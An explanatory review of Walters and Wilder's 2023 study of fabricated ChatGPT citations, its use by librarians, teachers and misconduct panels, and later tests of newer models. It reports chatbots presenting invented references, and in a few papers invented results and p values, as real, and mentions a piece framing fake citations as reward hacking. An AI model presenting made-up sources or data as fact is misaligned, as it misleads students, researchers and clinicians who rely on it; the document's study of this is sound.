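# How Walters and Wilder's 2023 study of ChatGPT's citations has been received and used

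## The 2023 study: what it measured, found and advised

In September 2023 the librarian William H. Walters and the sociologist Esther Isabelle Wilder published *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* in *Scientific Reports*. They had used two versions of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, to produce 84 short research papers, and then searched for every work the papers cited. Of the 636 works, 195 did not exist. Most of these came from the older version, GPT-3.5. It made up 55% of the works it cited, compared with 18% for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March.

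Both authors had studied scholarly publishing for years. Walters, who then ran the library of Manhattan College in New York, trained as a demographer. *Walters CV* lists papers with Wilder going back to 1997. He was also the sole author of a 2023 comparison of 16 programs meant to detect AI-written text. Wilder teaches at Lehman College and the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. According to the AAAS profile *Esther Wilder, Ph.D.*, she mainly studies how students learn to reason with numbers.

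ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained on text to continue or answer text. False output that such a model presents as fact is usually called hallucination, though Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, an editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia*, preferred "fabrications and falsifications". Walters and Wilder use "hallucination" for the general fault and "fabricated" for the kind they counted, citations to works that do not exist. By a citation they mean an entry in a reference list, not the note or parenthesis in the text that points to it. A citation to a real work may still contain a substantive error, meaning a wrong author, title, date, journal, volume, page or publisher. A model's fabrication rate is the share of its citations that are fabricated. Researchers have distinguished "fabricated" from "wrong" citations in different ways, so rates from two studies are not always comparable.

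### Six earlier counts

When Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues published their check of references generated by ChatGPT, *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, in April 2023, they knew of no earlier one. Five months later, Walters and Wilder listed six such checks, covering 732 citations, 51% of which were fabricated.

Nearly half of the 732 citations behind that average come from one study, in which Wagner and Ertl-Wagner put 88 radiology questions to ChatGPT and could not find 64% of the works it cited. Without that study, the pooled average drops to about 39%. Day found the highest rate, 94%, but from only 18 geography citations. Athaluri and colleagues found the lowest, 17%, which covers only journal articles; with book chapters and websites included, it might be as high as 23%.

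Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, help explain why the numbers vary. They had GPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers and checked all 115 references. They found that 47% were fabricated, 46% were real but inaccurate, and only 7% were both real and accurate. When they varied the prompt, the fabrication rate was 66% for papers on healthcare disparities and 34% for papers on recent advances. The rate also ranged from 10% in immunology to 75% in pulmonology, but the figures for individual fields are imprecise because each field had only about a dozen references.

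Five of the six counts were in medicine, and only one, with 19 citations, may have used GPT-4 (the table marks the version with a question mark). It was therefore unclear how well GPT-4 would do, or how well either version would do on the sort of question an ordinary student asks.

### Method

Walters and Wilder chose 42 topics typical of first-year composition courses at American universities. The topics included the health effects of e-cigarettes, the original purpose of Stonehenge, the effects of Brexit on the British economy and the historical origins of the idea of purgatory. Each model wrote one paper on each topic, in a fresh conversation, during the first week of April 2023. Walters and Wilder used the same prompt each time, changing only the question. They instructed the model to act as an academic researcher and write about 2,000 words, with parenthetical citations and a bibliography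 of at least five scholarly sources. When the text broke off, they typed "Please continue", and they discarded anything after the first bibliography.

No paper reached 2,000 words; the average was 834 for GPT-3.5 and 1,003 for GPT-4. GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works per paper (9.9 versus 5.3), so it produced 414 of the 636 citations. Twelve of the 42 GPT-3.5 papers cited fewer than the five sources requested.

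Neither model searched the web, so the 2023 figures describe references written from training alone. In a May 2023 letter, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations*, Salvagno, Taccone and Gerli explained that ChatGPT could not directly access the internet and had training data only up to 2021. Many later systems use retrieval, searching the web or a database before answering.

To decide whether a cited work existed, Walters and Wilder searched Google, Google Scholar, Amazon, PubMed, Scopus, WorldCat, the Directory of Open Access Journals and the sites of publishers and journals. If they found nothing, they browsed the cited journal issue. They counted a work as real if they found one whose title and author both matched or nearly matched the citation. An article cited to the wrong journal therefore counted as a real work with an error. This fairly lenient rule separates citations that a reader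 can correct, such as those with a wrong volume number, from citations to works that do not exist.

### Results

The fabrication rate varied a good deal by type of work. The number of citations behind each percentage is in brackets.

| Type of work | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All works | 55% (222) | 18% (414) |
| Journal articles | 73% (128) | 18% (255) |
| Books | 23% (78) | 8% (126) |
| Book chapters | 70% (10) | 70% (23) |
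| Websites | 50% (6) | 10% (10) |

Most of the improvement is in journal articles, where the rate fell from 73% to 18%. Articles made up a similar share of both models' references (58% and 62%), so a change in the types of work cited cannot explain the difference.

GPT-4 fabricated book chapters as often as GPT-3.5 did. About 7 of GPT-3.5's 10 chapter citations were fabricated, and about 16 of GPT-4's 23. With so few citations, the exact match between the two rates is probably chance. Still, chapters made up under 6% of GPT-4's citations but more than a fifth of its fabrications. Roughly four of GPT-3.5's seven fabricated chapters and three of GPT-4's sixteen were attributed to books that did not exist either.

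Invented articles were harder to spot because 98% of them were attributed to real journals. Confirming that the journal exists is therefore almost no evidence that the article does. Web links are not much help either. GPT-3.5 attached links to 18% of its fabricated citations and only 5% of its real ones, and when either model linked a real work, about a third of the links led somewhere else. Only one of the 84 papers, written by GPT-3.5, carried a warning that its bibliography entries were samples and did not represent actual sources.

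Among the citations to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had at least one substantive error. The most common errors were in numbers: GPT-3.5 gave an incorrect volume, issue or page for 34% of real articles and chapters, and an incorrect year for 22% of all real works. For GPT-4, the figures were 13% and 16%. Errors in titles were rarer, at 6% for GPT-3.5 and 3% for GPT-4, and most of the discrepancies in titles and authors' names were minor.

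The fabrication rate is a share of all citations, while the error rate is a share of only the real ones, so calculating how many sound references a student would have received requires both. Of GPT-3.5's 222 citations, 101 were to real works. Of those, 43% had an error, which leaves about 58 sound citations, or 26% of the total. Of GPT-4's 414 citations, 340 were to real works, and about 258 of those (62% of the total) had no errors. An average paper would therefore have between one and two sound references out of five from GPT-3.5, and about six out of ten from GPT-4.

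GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its citations, and some of the other 82% contained errors, so anyone who needed a correct reference list had to repair or delete nearly four entries in ten. For someone who was only looking for leads and could tolerate a wrong page number, about 82% of the citations were useful.

The result in medicine was much worse, though an error rate depends partly on how much detail the prompt asks for. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that only 7% of the references they checked were both real and accurate. Their prompt also required each article's identification number in the PubMed database, and the model got more than 90% of those numbers wrong. They thought accuracy would plausibly have been better without that requirement.

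Walters and Wilder did not check the papers' text systematically, but they found plainly false statements in a quick reading. Five of the 84 "literature reviews" were presented as empirical studies, with invented methods and results. One of these, from GPT-4, included made-up correlation coefficients, regression coefficients and *p* values. The better model could therefore invent worse things than a false reference, but the five cases were found in passing and can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

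### Limits

These figures come from one prompt, two models and a single week. Each model wrote only one paper per topic, so the data can't show how much the rate would have changed on a second attempt. The study gives no confidence intervals.

A second study of the same two models shows how much this can matter. In *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles*, Chen and Chen (2023) questioned GPT-4 between 20 April and 6 May 2023 about learning health systems, which build research into everyday care, and asked GPT-3.5 about the same topics for comparison. The study appeared in August and is not among the six earlier counts. They judged 20.6% of GPT-4's 257 articles to be fake, close to the 18% that Walters and Wilder found for articles. They judged 98.1% of GPT-3.5's 162 articles to be fake, compared with 73% in Walters and Wilder's study.

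Part of that gap may come from the task. Chen and Chen often asked for ten articles at a time, sometimes on subjects as narrow as predicting stroke risk with one software library, and they noticed that narrower topics tended to produce more fakes. Part may also come from how they counted fakes, since they checked year, volume, issue and pages as well as title and authors, and treated any article that failed the check as fake. GPT-3.5's rate of fake citations can therefore differ from 55% when the task or the counting method changes.

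Three other medical studies from August and September 2023 also reported fabricated references. *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* found that 31% of 610 references were fabricated. The share was 66% of 115 in *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, which covered migraine prevention, and 15% of 86 in *ChatGPT and artificial hallucinations in stem cell research*.

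Walters and Wilder also kept their 42 topics general, avoiding specialised science because first-year students seldom write about it. This suited their purpose, but it makes the results a poor guide to what a researcher in a narrow field would have found. If the pattern that Chen and Chen noticed holds more widely, such a researcher would have found more fabricated citations.

Walters and Wilder checked whether each cited work existed and whether its details were right. They also found every cited work, including the invented ones, at least broadly relevant to the paper's topic. However, they did not test whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for. A reference could pass every check in the study and still be attached to a claim that the cited author would reject, so the 62% worked out above does not measure how often references support the text.

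### The advice

Walters and Wilder's advice is modest. They caution users of ChatGPT to check the citations it generates and "to evaluate the quality of the cited works themselves". The second step is easy to overlook, but a citation that passes the first check may still point to a poor source. At least two of GPT-3.5's fabricated citations named journals whose publishers appear on a list of suspected predatory publishers, meaning those that take authors' fees without proper review.

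Walters and Wilder did not tell people to stop using ChatGPT. Chen and Chen came closer, writing that nobody should use references from GPT-3.5, though they accepted those from GPT-4 after manual checking.

Users have to check the chatbot's citations outside the chatbot itself. Walters and Wilder report that ChatGPT often answers wrongly when asked whether a citation is correct, but they take this from earlier publications and did not test it themselves.

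Walters and Wilder give this advice because they think generative AI does not deserve the trust that researchers justifiably place in other software. Researchers don't recalculate a statistics program's results by hand, for example, and the program carries out a defined calculation. ChatGPT, as they describe it, processes language rather than information, and imitates the texts it learned from without necessarily reproducing their content. Users therefore have to find out how far they can trust it, and revise that judgement as the technology improves.

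Because of the last part, the advice does not depend on the percentages. A lower fabrication rate would be a reason to trust a model more, and the rate had already dropped from 55% to 18% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released months apart. But in August 2023 GPT-4 cost $20 a month while GPT-3.5 was free, and Walters and Wilder could not know how many people were using the better model.

Walters and Wilder also briefly suggest that instructors look for fabricated citations in student work and that editors keep them out of journals. They suggest in passing that models may fabricate citations because they fail to recognise which text is bibliographic data.

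Walters has since become dean of library affairs at Southern Illinois University Carbondale. In an article on the appointment, *SIU chooses dean for Library Affairs*, Rosenbery (2025) quoted him in favour of "a broad view when evaluating new technologies", one that includes their short- and long-term effects on teaching and research. The remark is consistent with the 2023 advice, but it doesn't mention ChatGPT or citations, so it doesn't show what he thinks of newer models.

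## Libraries and classrooms, 2023 to 2026

Librarians were already dealing with invented references before Walters and Wilder counted them. Two weeks before the study appeared, Hicks (2023) reported in *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant*, an article for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, that a medical library at the University of Southern California had received a request for 35 sources. The researcher who wanted them had got the list from ChatGPT, and the librarian Amy Chatfield could not find any of them. Each had an author, a journal, a date and page numbers, but every title contained the term "loan-out corporation", and many were dated 2018 or 2019, suspiciously soon after the 2018 tax law that made the term popular.

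By then libraries were running workshops and putting up web pages to warn that ChatGPT could not find sources. Two Duke University librarians, Hannah Rozear and Sarah Park, advised readers to ask it for suitable databases, writing tips or ideas instead. Park also told Hicks about a professor who had students generate ten citations with ChatGPT and then pointed out what was wrong with each. One reason for such lessons, according to Walters and Wilder, is that students who know about fabricated citations will "presumably" take the literature review more seriously, or at least check what ChatGPT gives them, though the study did not test this.

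In September 2023, iSchools, an association of library and information schools, published a news feature on the study titled *Citation Accuracy in ChatGPT*. It reported the main percentages correctly but described the 636 citations as a target, when they were the total that ChatGPT produced. iSchools added that the errors "may be a blessing in disguise" for teachers who want to catch students cheating. Walters and Wilder had made a similar but more cautious suggestion.

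### How library advice changed

Much library advice on fake citations does not draw on Walters and Wilder. At the University of Nebraska Medical Center, Bishop, in *AI Hallucinations with Citations*, warned that 98.1% of the articles cited by GPT-3.5 and 20.6% of those cited by GPT-4 were fake. Bishop credits these figures only to "a recent study", but they match Chen and Chen's. Walters and Wilder's figure for GPT-3.5 was much lower, at 55%, so the choice of study mattered. Bishop's advice on checking citations applies whichever study is used. It tells readers to search for the exact title in quotation marks, compare the volume and page numbers with the journal's own, and look for the author's list of publications.

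Advice about what ChatGPT could do went out of date faster than advice about checking its citations. In spring 2024 Kim Looby, a librarian at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, recorded a video on academic sources for an online writing course. In *Obsolete within Two Weeks*, Looby recalls that ChatGPT then declined to give citations and suggested search terms instead. When the students watched the video two weeks later, ChatGPT was supplying citations to real articles. Looby had said in the video that it was made in spring 2024, but now thinks such videos need an exact date.

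By November 2025, the library at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute was treating made-up citations as partly a past problem. In *I can't find the citations that ChatGPT gave me*, Liz K explains that ChatGPT often made up citations until late 2024 because it could not search the web, and that web search has made this "less of a problem". Liz K still recommends the library's search, Google Scholar or subject databases, because a chatbot's search engine may be out of date, some sites may block it, and the chatbot may summarise a source wrongly.

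Other librarians still see many invented references. Maguire, at San Diego State University, reports in *What is an AI hallucination?* (last updated April 2026) that students often come looking for books and articles that do not exist. Ojala expected such requests to decline as the problem became better known, but writes in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem* (2026) that "the requests keep coming". Neither gives a count. The requests could continue even as fabrication rates fall if more people ask chatbots for sources.

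Looby, Liz K and Ojala cite no study of fabricated citations, and Maguire refers students to an article in *Nature*. The resemblance between their advice and Walters and Wilder's is not evidence of influence, because Duke's librarians were giving much the same advice in March 2023, before Walters and Wilder had collected their data.

### Library research and teaching

Oladokun, Enakrire and colleagues (2025) ran their own test in *Hallucitation in Scientific Writing*, published in the *Journal of Web Librarianship*. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 and the newer 4o to answer questions about librarianship with citations, then looked for the cited works in Google Scholar and on publishers' websites. They classed 42.9% of 3.5's citations and 51.8% of 4o's as false or non-existent. Only 3.92% and 6.35%, respectively, were accurate, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

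This seems to contradict the large improvement that Walters and Wilder found between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Part of the explanation may be that the two studies counted false references differently. Oladokun and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 often invented whole sources, while GPT-4o made subtler errors such as naming the wrong journal. Walters and Wilder did not count a real article with the wrong journal as false. If Oladokun and colleagues did, their 51.8% includes references that a reader could correct.

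The librarian Joel Blechinger doubts that counts of fabricated citations are the right thing to study. In *Probabilistic Obliteration and Formulaic Fabrication* (2026), he cites Walters and Wilder's paper as one of several "fabrication-audit-style" studies. He objects that each audit describes a changing system at a single moment, so its figures soon go out of date. He also argues, following the linguist Emily Bender, that a lower fabrication rate may do more harm, because people will trust the system more and stop checking.

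The first objection applies to the percentages but not to Walters and Wilder's advice, which doesn't depend on them. The second is a prediction about behaviour, which Blechinger's theoretical article doesn't test.

His own argument starts from the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that a reference both leads readers to a work and gives its author public credit. A fabricated citation leads readers to no work, and though it may name a real scholar, it credits them with something they didn't write. Blechinger suspects that the scholars named are those already cited most, which would work against efforts to credit neglected scholars.

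Blechinger thinks chatbots can imitate references so easily because citation had already become a formula. Students mostly learn to format references and avoid accusations of plagiarism. In slides for an earlier talk with the same title, Blechinger (2025) asks what would happen if librarians taught citation as a way of recognising authors as people, and so helped students see themselves as authors too. He also asks what it would mean to teach openly against official style guides. The American Psychological Association, for example, tells writers to name OpenAI as the author of ChatGPT's text. In one workshop he used an alternative from the writing instructor Anna Mills, which lists the author as "Unknown human authors statistically remixed by ChatGPT". He concedes that this is useless for finding a source, but it is meant to restore credit to the people whose writing the model learned from.

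This argument for teaching attribution would still hold if models stopped inventing references, because a student can paste in an accurate citation without having read the work. It is unknown whether such teaching would change what students do.

For a chemistry assignment at the University of Michigan, students in two courses attended a library lecture on fake references and how to check for them, then wrote essays with chatbots' help and had to verify every citation. The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* reports that 47% of 456 generated citations had at least one fabricated element, most often a year, issue or volume. This measure is much looser than Walters and Wilder's fabrication rate, and the library does not cite their study. Only 58% of the citations that students confirmed as real were relevant to the essay, a problem that Walters and Wilder did not find.

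Despite the lecture and the instructions, fabricated references remained in 49% of the final reports. Some of these may have been real works with wrong details, if the library used the same loose definition. Still, the result suggests that a warning alone doesn't get students to finish checking their references, even when errors are common enough to justify the effort. Students often spent more than an hour checking. The library recommends checkpoints where instructors can assess this work.

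### Fabricated citations as evidence

Walters and Wilder suggested that instructors who need to detect AI-written text examine the works it cites. They described fabricated citations and errors in volume, page and other numbers as "distinctive" of ChatGPT's text. As far as they knew, no publicly available AI-text detector checked for fabricated citations.

Walters and Wilder's data show how often ChatGPT made these citation errors, but not whether the errors are distinctive. They would be distinctive only if students rarely made them unaided, and the study can't show that because ChatGPT wrote all 84 papers.

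Errors in numbers probably aren't rare enough. Ojala, who once had a part-time job checking bibliographies, found mistakes even in those of full professors. People also copy references from other works without looking at the originals. Basaraba (2026), in *Moving Citational Justice from the Print Age into the Artificial Intelligence Age*, relays the term "neglectful citation" for this habit. An error can survive for decades this way. Ojala recounts how someone who knew no Czech mistook the title of an 1887 paper on dysentery for its author, and the imaginary "O. Uplavici" went uncorrected until 1938.

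A reference to a work that nobody can find is stronger evidence, but students also invented such references before ChatGPT. In 2015 a student at the University of Toronto submitted a report citing two articles, one supposedly from Harvard, that the professor could not find through Google or the university's databases. The student never produced the articles or explained them. A university tribunal inferred that the student had knowingly made them up, and in 2019 an appeal panel dismissed the student's challenge to the standard of proof.

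The Toronto tribunal did not need to know how the references came about. A teacher who wants to show that a student used AI does need to know, and a fabricated citation alone is not enough to prove it. The citation shows that the student never read the cited work, which doesn't exist, but not who wrote the essay or whether the student meant to deceive anyone. At Michigan, where AI was allowed, a fabricated citation was evidence only of poor checking.

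A dispute at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore depended on these distinctions. In 2025 three students received zeros for essays in a course that banned AI. Mothership's *NTU fails 3 students for GenAI usage, students say they didn't cheat* (2025) quotes the university as saying all three essays contained references, links or statistics that do not exist. Two of the students denied citing non-existent sources. One said she had made typing mistakes and used an online tool to sort her references. The other said she had used ChatGPT only to format her bibliography. Malay Mail (2025) reported that a member of a review panel agreed the sorting tool was not generative AI.

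The third student's account, in RICE's *The NTU Saga Reveals a Troubling Lack of Clarity*, describes another way false details can enter a list of real sources. He said that ChatGPT had mislabelled some references while organising them, and that he had missed a few when correcting the list. His professor initially deducted ten marks, but the university later changed the mark to zero. If his account is right, the faulty references did show that he had used ChatGPT, but the errors came from using it to tidy his bibliography. He also admitted using it to summarise papers and find information in them, and said he had then read the originals.

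In July NTU (2025) announced that an appeal panel had upheld one student's zero after finding 14 instances of false citations or data, which were "not mere typographical errors". The total combines false citations with false data, so readers cannot tell from it how many of the cited works did not exist.

The student complaints body for England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), has dealt with a similar case. Detection software had flagged a postgraduate's work as largely AI-generated, and the university treated the essay's fake references as a strong sign of AI use. The student blamed poor record-keeping and supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. According to the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, the university failed the student without showing why this evidence was unpersuasive. After the OIA raised its concerns, the university offered to reconsider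 the case from the beginning.

The OIA puts the burden of proof on universities in its guidance to them, *Complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct*. It advises them to weigh a range of evidence, ask for notes and drafts, and give clear reasons. Asking the student for the work itself is the obvious first step when a reference is doubtful. A student who can produce a work that roughly matches the entry has a much better case than the student in Toronto.

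Better models make fabricated citations less useful for catching AI use. If a student copies ten references from a chatbot without checking them, the chance that at least one is fabricated is 1 − 0.82<sup>10</sup>, or about 86%, at GPT-4's 2023 fabrication rate of 18%. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports a rate of 7.13% for references on orthopaedic guidelines, which would lower the chance to about 52%. At a rate of 1%, it would be under 10%. These figures treat each reference as independent; if fabrications cluster in certain topics, the chances are lower.

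The errors that remain also look more like human ones. In *Assessing Metadata Quality*, Oladokun, Ogunjimi and colleagues (2025) checked 200 references from ChatGPT-5 and found that 74% were fully accurate and another 20.5% were wrong only in the DOI, the article's permanent identifier. An accurate reference list never proved that a student had avoided AI, and it is now even weaker evidence of that.

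### Checking dissertations

Examiners still have a reason to check references, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, propose a way for computing lecturers to check them with ordinary chatbots. They sort faults into three levels by how hard they are to detect. They tested the checks for the first two levels on 100 citations from student dissertations, after planting ten faults at each of those levels.

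| Level | Fault | Check | Result of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The work does not exist | Look up the DOI, link or title | Claude found 10 of 10, Gemini 9 of 10 |
| 2 | True and false details are mixed | Compare authors, year, venue, volume and pages with a database record | Claude found "several"; no count given |
| 3 | The work is real but does not support the claim | Read the cited passage or abstract for a sample of claims | Not tested |

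In their first prompt, Ali and Elawady tell the chatbot to search outside databases and give a link for each work it finds. An examiner can then open the links instead of relying on the chatbot's own claims, which Walters and Wilder had warned against trusting.

The first two levels overlap, since an invented article credited to a real author in a real journal fits both. Such mixtures are common. Blechinger cites the librarian Alex Watson's study of 46 suspect citations from the University of Mississippi, in which two were wholly invented and 44 combined real and false elements. Gemini's one miss was an invented title that closely resembled a real one, so the trial's high scores may not hold for more plausible fakes.

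The sample is also small. Even ten out of ten is consistent with a true detection rate of about 70%. More importantly for students, Ali and Elawady give no false positive rate, the share of correct citations that the chatbots flagged. At a rate of 5%, a dissertation with 80 correct references would produce four false alarms. Ali and Elawady recognise that gaps in databases and unusual formatting can cause false alarms, and they tell examiners to check flagged references by hand instead of rejecting them automatically.

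They cite Walters and Wilder for the scale of the problem but list "fabricated DOIs" among the errors found in 2023. Walters and Wilder did not count false DOIs as a type of error, though they recorded whether the links in citations worked.

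## Tests of newer models, 2025 to 2026

Walters and Wilder found that the fabrication rate fell from 55% for GPT-3.5 to 18% for GPT-4, but later tests do not show a continued steady decline. In the test most like theirs, a newer OpenAI model did about as well as GPT-4. Other researchers have reported rates below 10% and above 90%, using different models, tasks and definitions of a fabricated citation.

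### References from memory

For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o in June 2025 for six literature reviews on mental disorders. They modelled their prompts on Walters and Wilder's and used much the same rule for deciding whether a work was real, but they asked for at least 20 citations per review instead of five. They gave the model no retrieved sources. GPT-4o fabricated 35 of its 176 citations (19.9%), which is too close to the 18% Walters and Wilder found for GPT-4 to count as a change.

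The fabrication rate was 6% for major depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which are less familiar and less studied. In a general review of depression, 1 of 35 citations was fabricated, compared with 11 of 24 in a review of digital treatments for binge eating. This fits the pattern that Chen and Chen noticed in 2023, though for body dysmorphic disorder, the general review had a higher rate than the specialised one.

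Linardon and colleagues conclude that nearly two-thirds of the citations were fabricated or inaccurate, but their counts give 99 of 176, or 56%. They treated wrong DOIs as errors, which Walters and Wilder did not, so the two studies' error rates are not comparable.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 citations from ten models in four fields. The reported fabrication rates range from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). Most of the ten are small or cheap models, and Naser deliberately left out the largest ones.

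These rates are probably too high. Naser's software scored each citation from 0 to 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and counted anything below 80 as fabricated. Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini with web search, check some of the citations. It classified as real 71 of 75 citations with scores from 65 to 79, and 8 of 75 with lower scores. With the cut-off at 65, the range shrinks to 9.3–23.8%, and the rate for all ten models combined drops from 42% to 17%. Haiku 4.5 is still worse than Haiku 3.5, at 22.8% against 19.2%.

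When Naser asked for recent papers, 74% of the citations counted as fabricated, compared with 55% for classic ones. Both figures are above the overall 42%, so the total must include other citations, probably from prompts in which the models chose papers from a list of candidates. Those prompts may also have lowered the study's rates.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included larger models. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched nothing in four indexes. Overall, 55.4% of the responses were fabricated, ranging from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model.

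Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. Among models that rarely declined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 13.0%.

The models often cited a real paper but got some of its details wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 each gave a real paper with a working identifier about 77% of the time, but Opus 4.6 got every detail right in 54.6% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in only 19.9%. The most common error was to give the right first author and invent the others.

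This was a harder task than Walters and Wilder's. A model writing about Stonehenge can cite any works it remembers on the subject, while a passage on a narrow biomedical point leaves far fewer to choose from. Because 50 of the 69 passages had carried a fabricated reference when they were published, there may have been no paper that fitted them exactly. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses, but this rate can't be compared directly with GPT-4's in Walters and Wilder's study.

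### Chatbots with web search

Tests of consumer chatbots show that a search function alone does not prevent fabricated references. Search should still reduce fabrication, because a model can copy a reference it has found instead of recalling one.

In February 2025, Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista asked the free versions of eight chatbots for ten references in each of five subjects (*Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval*, 2025). Of the 400 references, 39.8% were wrong or fabricated and only 26.5% were fully correct. Perplexity is built around web search, but 72% of its references were wrong or fabricated. Copilot fabricated all 50 of its references, repeating the same ten in every subject with only the titles and journals changed.

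Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista found that 19 of ChatGPT's 50 references (38%) were wrong or fabricated. They call this a notable reduction from Walters and Wilder's 55%, but that figure covers only fabricated references and is for GPT-3.5. The 38% would look like a rise if compared with Walters and Wilder's 18% for GPT-4. Neither comparison is sound, because the free ChatGPT ran on a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini.

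Grok and DeepSeek fabricated no references, but at least 80% of the references they gave were to books, often standard textbooks. Across all eight chatbots, 13% of the book references were wrong or fabricated, compared with 78% of the references to journal articles. Walters and Wilder had found a similar gap for GPT-3.5.

For *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five medical students each asked the paid version of ChatGPT 70 questions based on orthopaedic guidelines. It fabricated 195 of the 2,736 references it gave (7.13%). That rate may be slightly too high, because the study counted works missing from PubMed as fabricated. Only 49.34% of the references were correct in every detail, and only 28 of the 350 answers had an entirely correct reference list.

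ChatGPT could search the web during this test, but the students did not record when it did, so the result does not show how much search helped. An earlier study of GPT-4o mini used a similar method on hip-fracture guidelines and found a rate of 7.9%. The low rate for ChatGPT-5 may therefore be due as much to the subject as to the model.

A test in economics gave a much worse result. In April 2025, Buchanan and colleagues gave a version of GPT-4o with web search the same prompts they had used in their 2023 study of ChatGPT's citations. At least a third of the references were not real, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs*. The 2023 study had found that over 30% of GPT-3.5's citations did not exist. The newer model also cited sources such as Investopedia, although the prompt asked for published papers.

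Deep research agents run many searches and write a long report with sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web links in such reports, not the references themselves. They called a link hallucinated if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of the page. The rate was 10.7% for two agents and 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search.

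The average for the agents mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their links and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than that of most models with ordinary search, so agents are not necessarily worse than those models.

A citation with a broken link can still refer to a real article. Fabricated citations can also have working links. Linardon and colleagues found that 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to GPT-4o's fabricated citations led to real but unrelated articles. Broken links are easy to repair. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of links that did not work fell below 1%.

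### Academic search tools

The librarian Aaron Tay argues in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that academic search tools have largely solved the problem of fabricated references. Tools such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind search curated databases instead of the open web, and their makers can design them so that the model never writes a reference.

In one such design, the database attaches an identifier to each passage of text. The model writes its answer with these identifiers in place of citations. Ordinary software then checks that each identifier belongs to a passage the search returned, and replaces it with the stored reference. An identifier that the model invented fails this check.

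*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports that when 11 models chose papers to cite from records they were given, at most 1.2% of their citations matched no record, even before any such check. For Claude Opus 4.8 the figure was 0.09%, compared with the 21.3% that Topaz and colleagues found when it answered from memory. The tasks were different, but access to the records very likely explains most of such a large gap.

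Tay does not expect open web search to work as well, because the web already contains false references. Google Scholar, for example, creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. One non-existent paper had 43 citations there, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it said the paper existed and pointed to a page that only cited it.

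There is little evidence that existing academic tools never fabricate references. Tay relies on a 2023 thesis that found no fabricated references from Scopus AI, Elicit or SciSpace. A 2024 comparison of six tools, summarised by Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista, found that Elicit and SciSpace had the lowest fabrication rates, which may still be above zero.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) quotes fabrication rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal tools that search a case-law database. This seems to be a stronger objection, but the figures are not rates of invented cases. The study behind them, by Magesh and colleagues, also counted answers that were wrong or that cited real sources for claims those sources did not support.

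A model using the design with identifiers can still cite a real source that does not support the claim, which Tay calls "citation unfaithfulness". Walters and Wilder did not test for this, and neither did Topaz and colleagues or the orthopaedic study. A clinician could therefore rely on at most the 49.34% of ChatGPT-5's references that were correct in every detail.

### Comparing the rates

| Test | Models | Task | Counted as fabricated | Search | Rate |
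|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | Short paper on a general topic | No work with a similar title and author | No | 18% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Review of a mental disorder | No work with a similar title and authors | Not requested | 19.9% |
| Naser | Ten, mostly small | List of papers on a topic | Weak match in three databases | No | 11.4–56.8% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26, small and large | One missing biomedical reference | Title not in four indexes | No | 10.2–98.4% |
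| Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista | Eight free chatbots | Ten references for a student project | Wrong or fabricated | Varied | 0–100% |
| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | ChatGPT-5 | References for treatment advice | Non-existent or not in PubMed | Available | 7.13% |
| Economist Writing Every Day | GPT-4o | References on economics | "Not real" | Yes | At least a third |
| Rao and colleagues | Ten models and agents | Research questions | Dead link with no archived copy | Yes | 3–13% of links |

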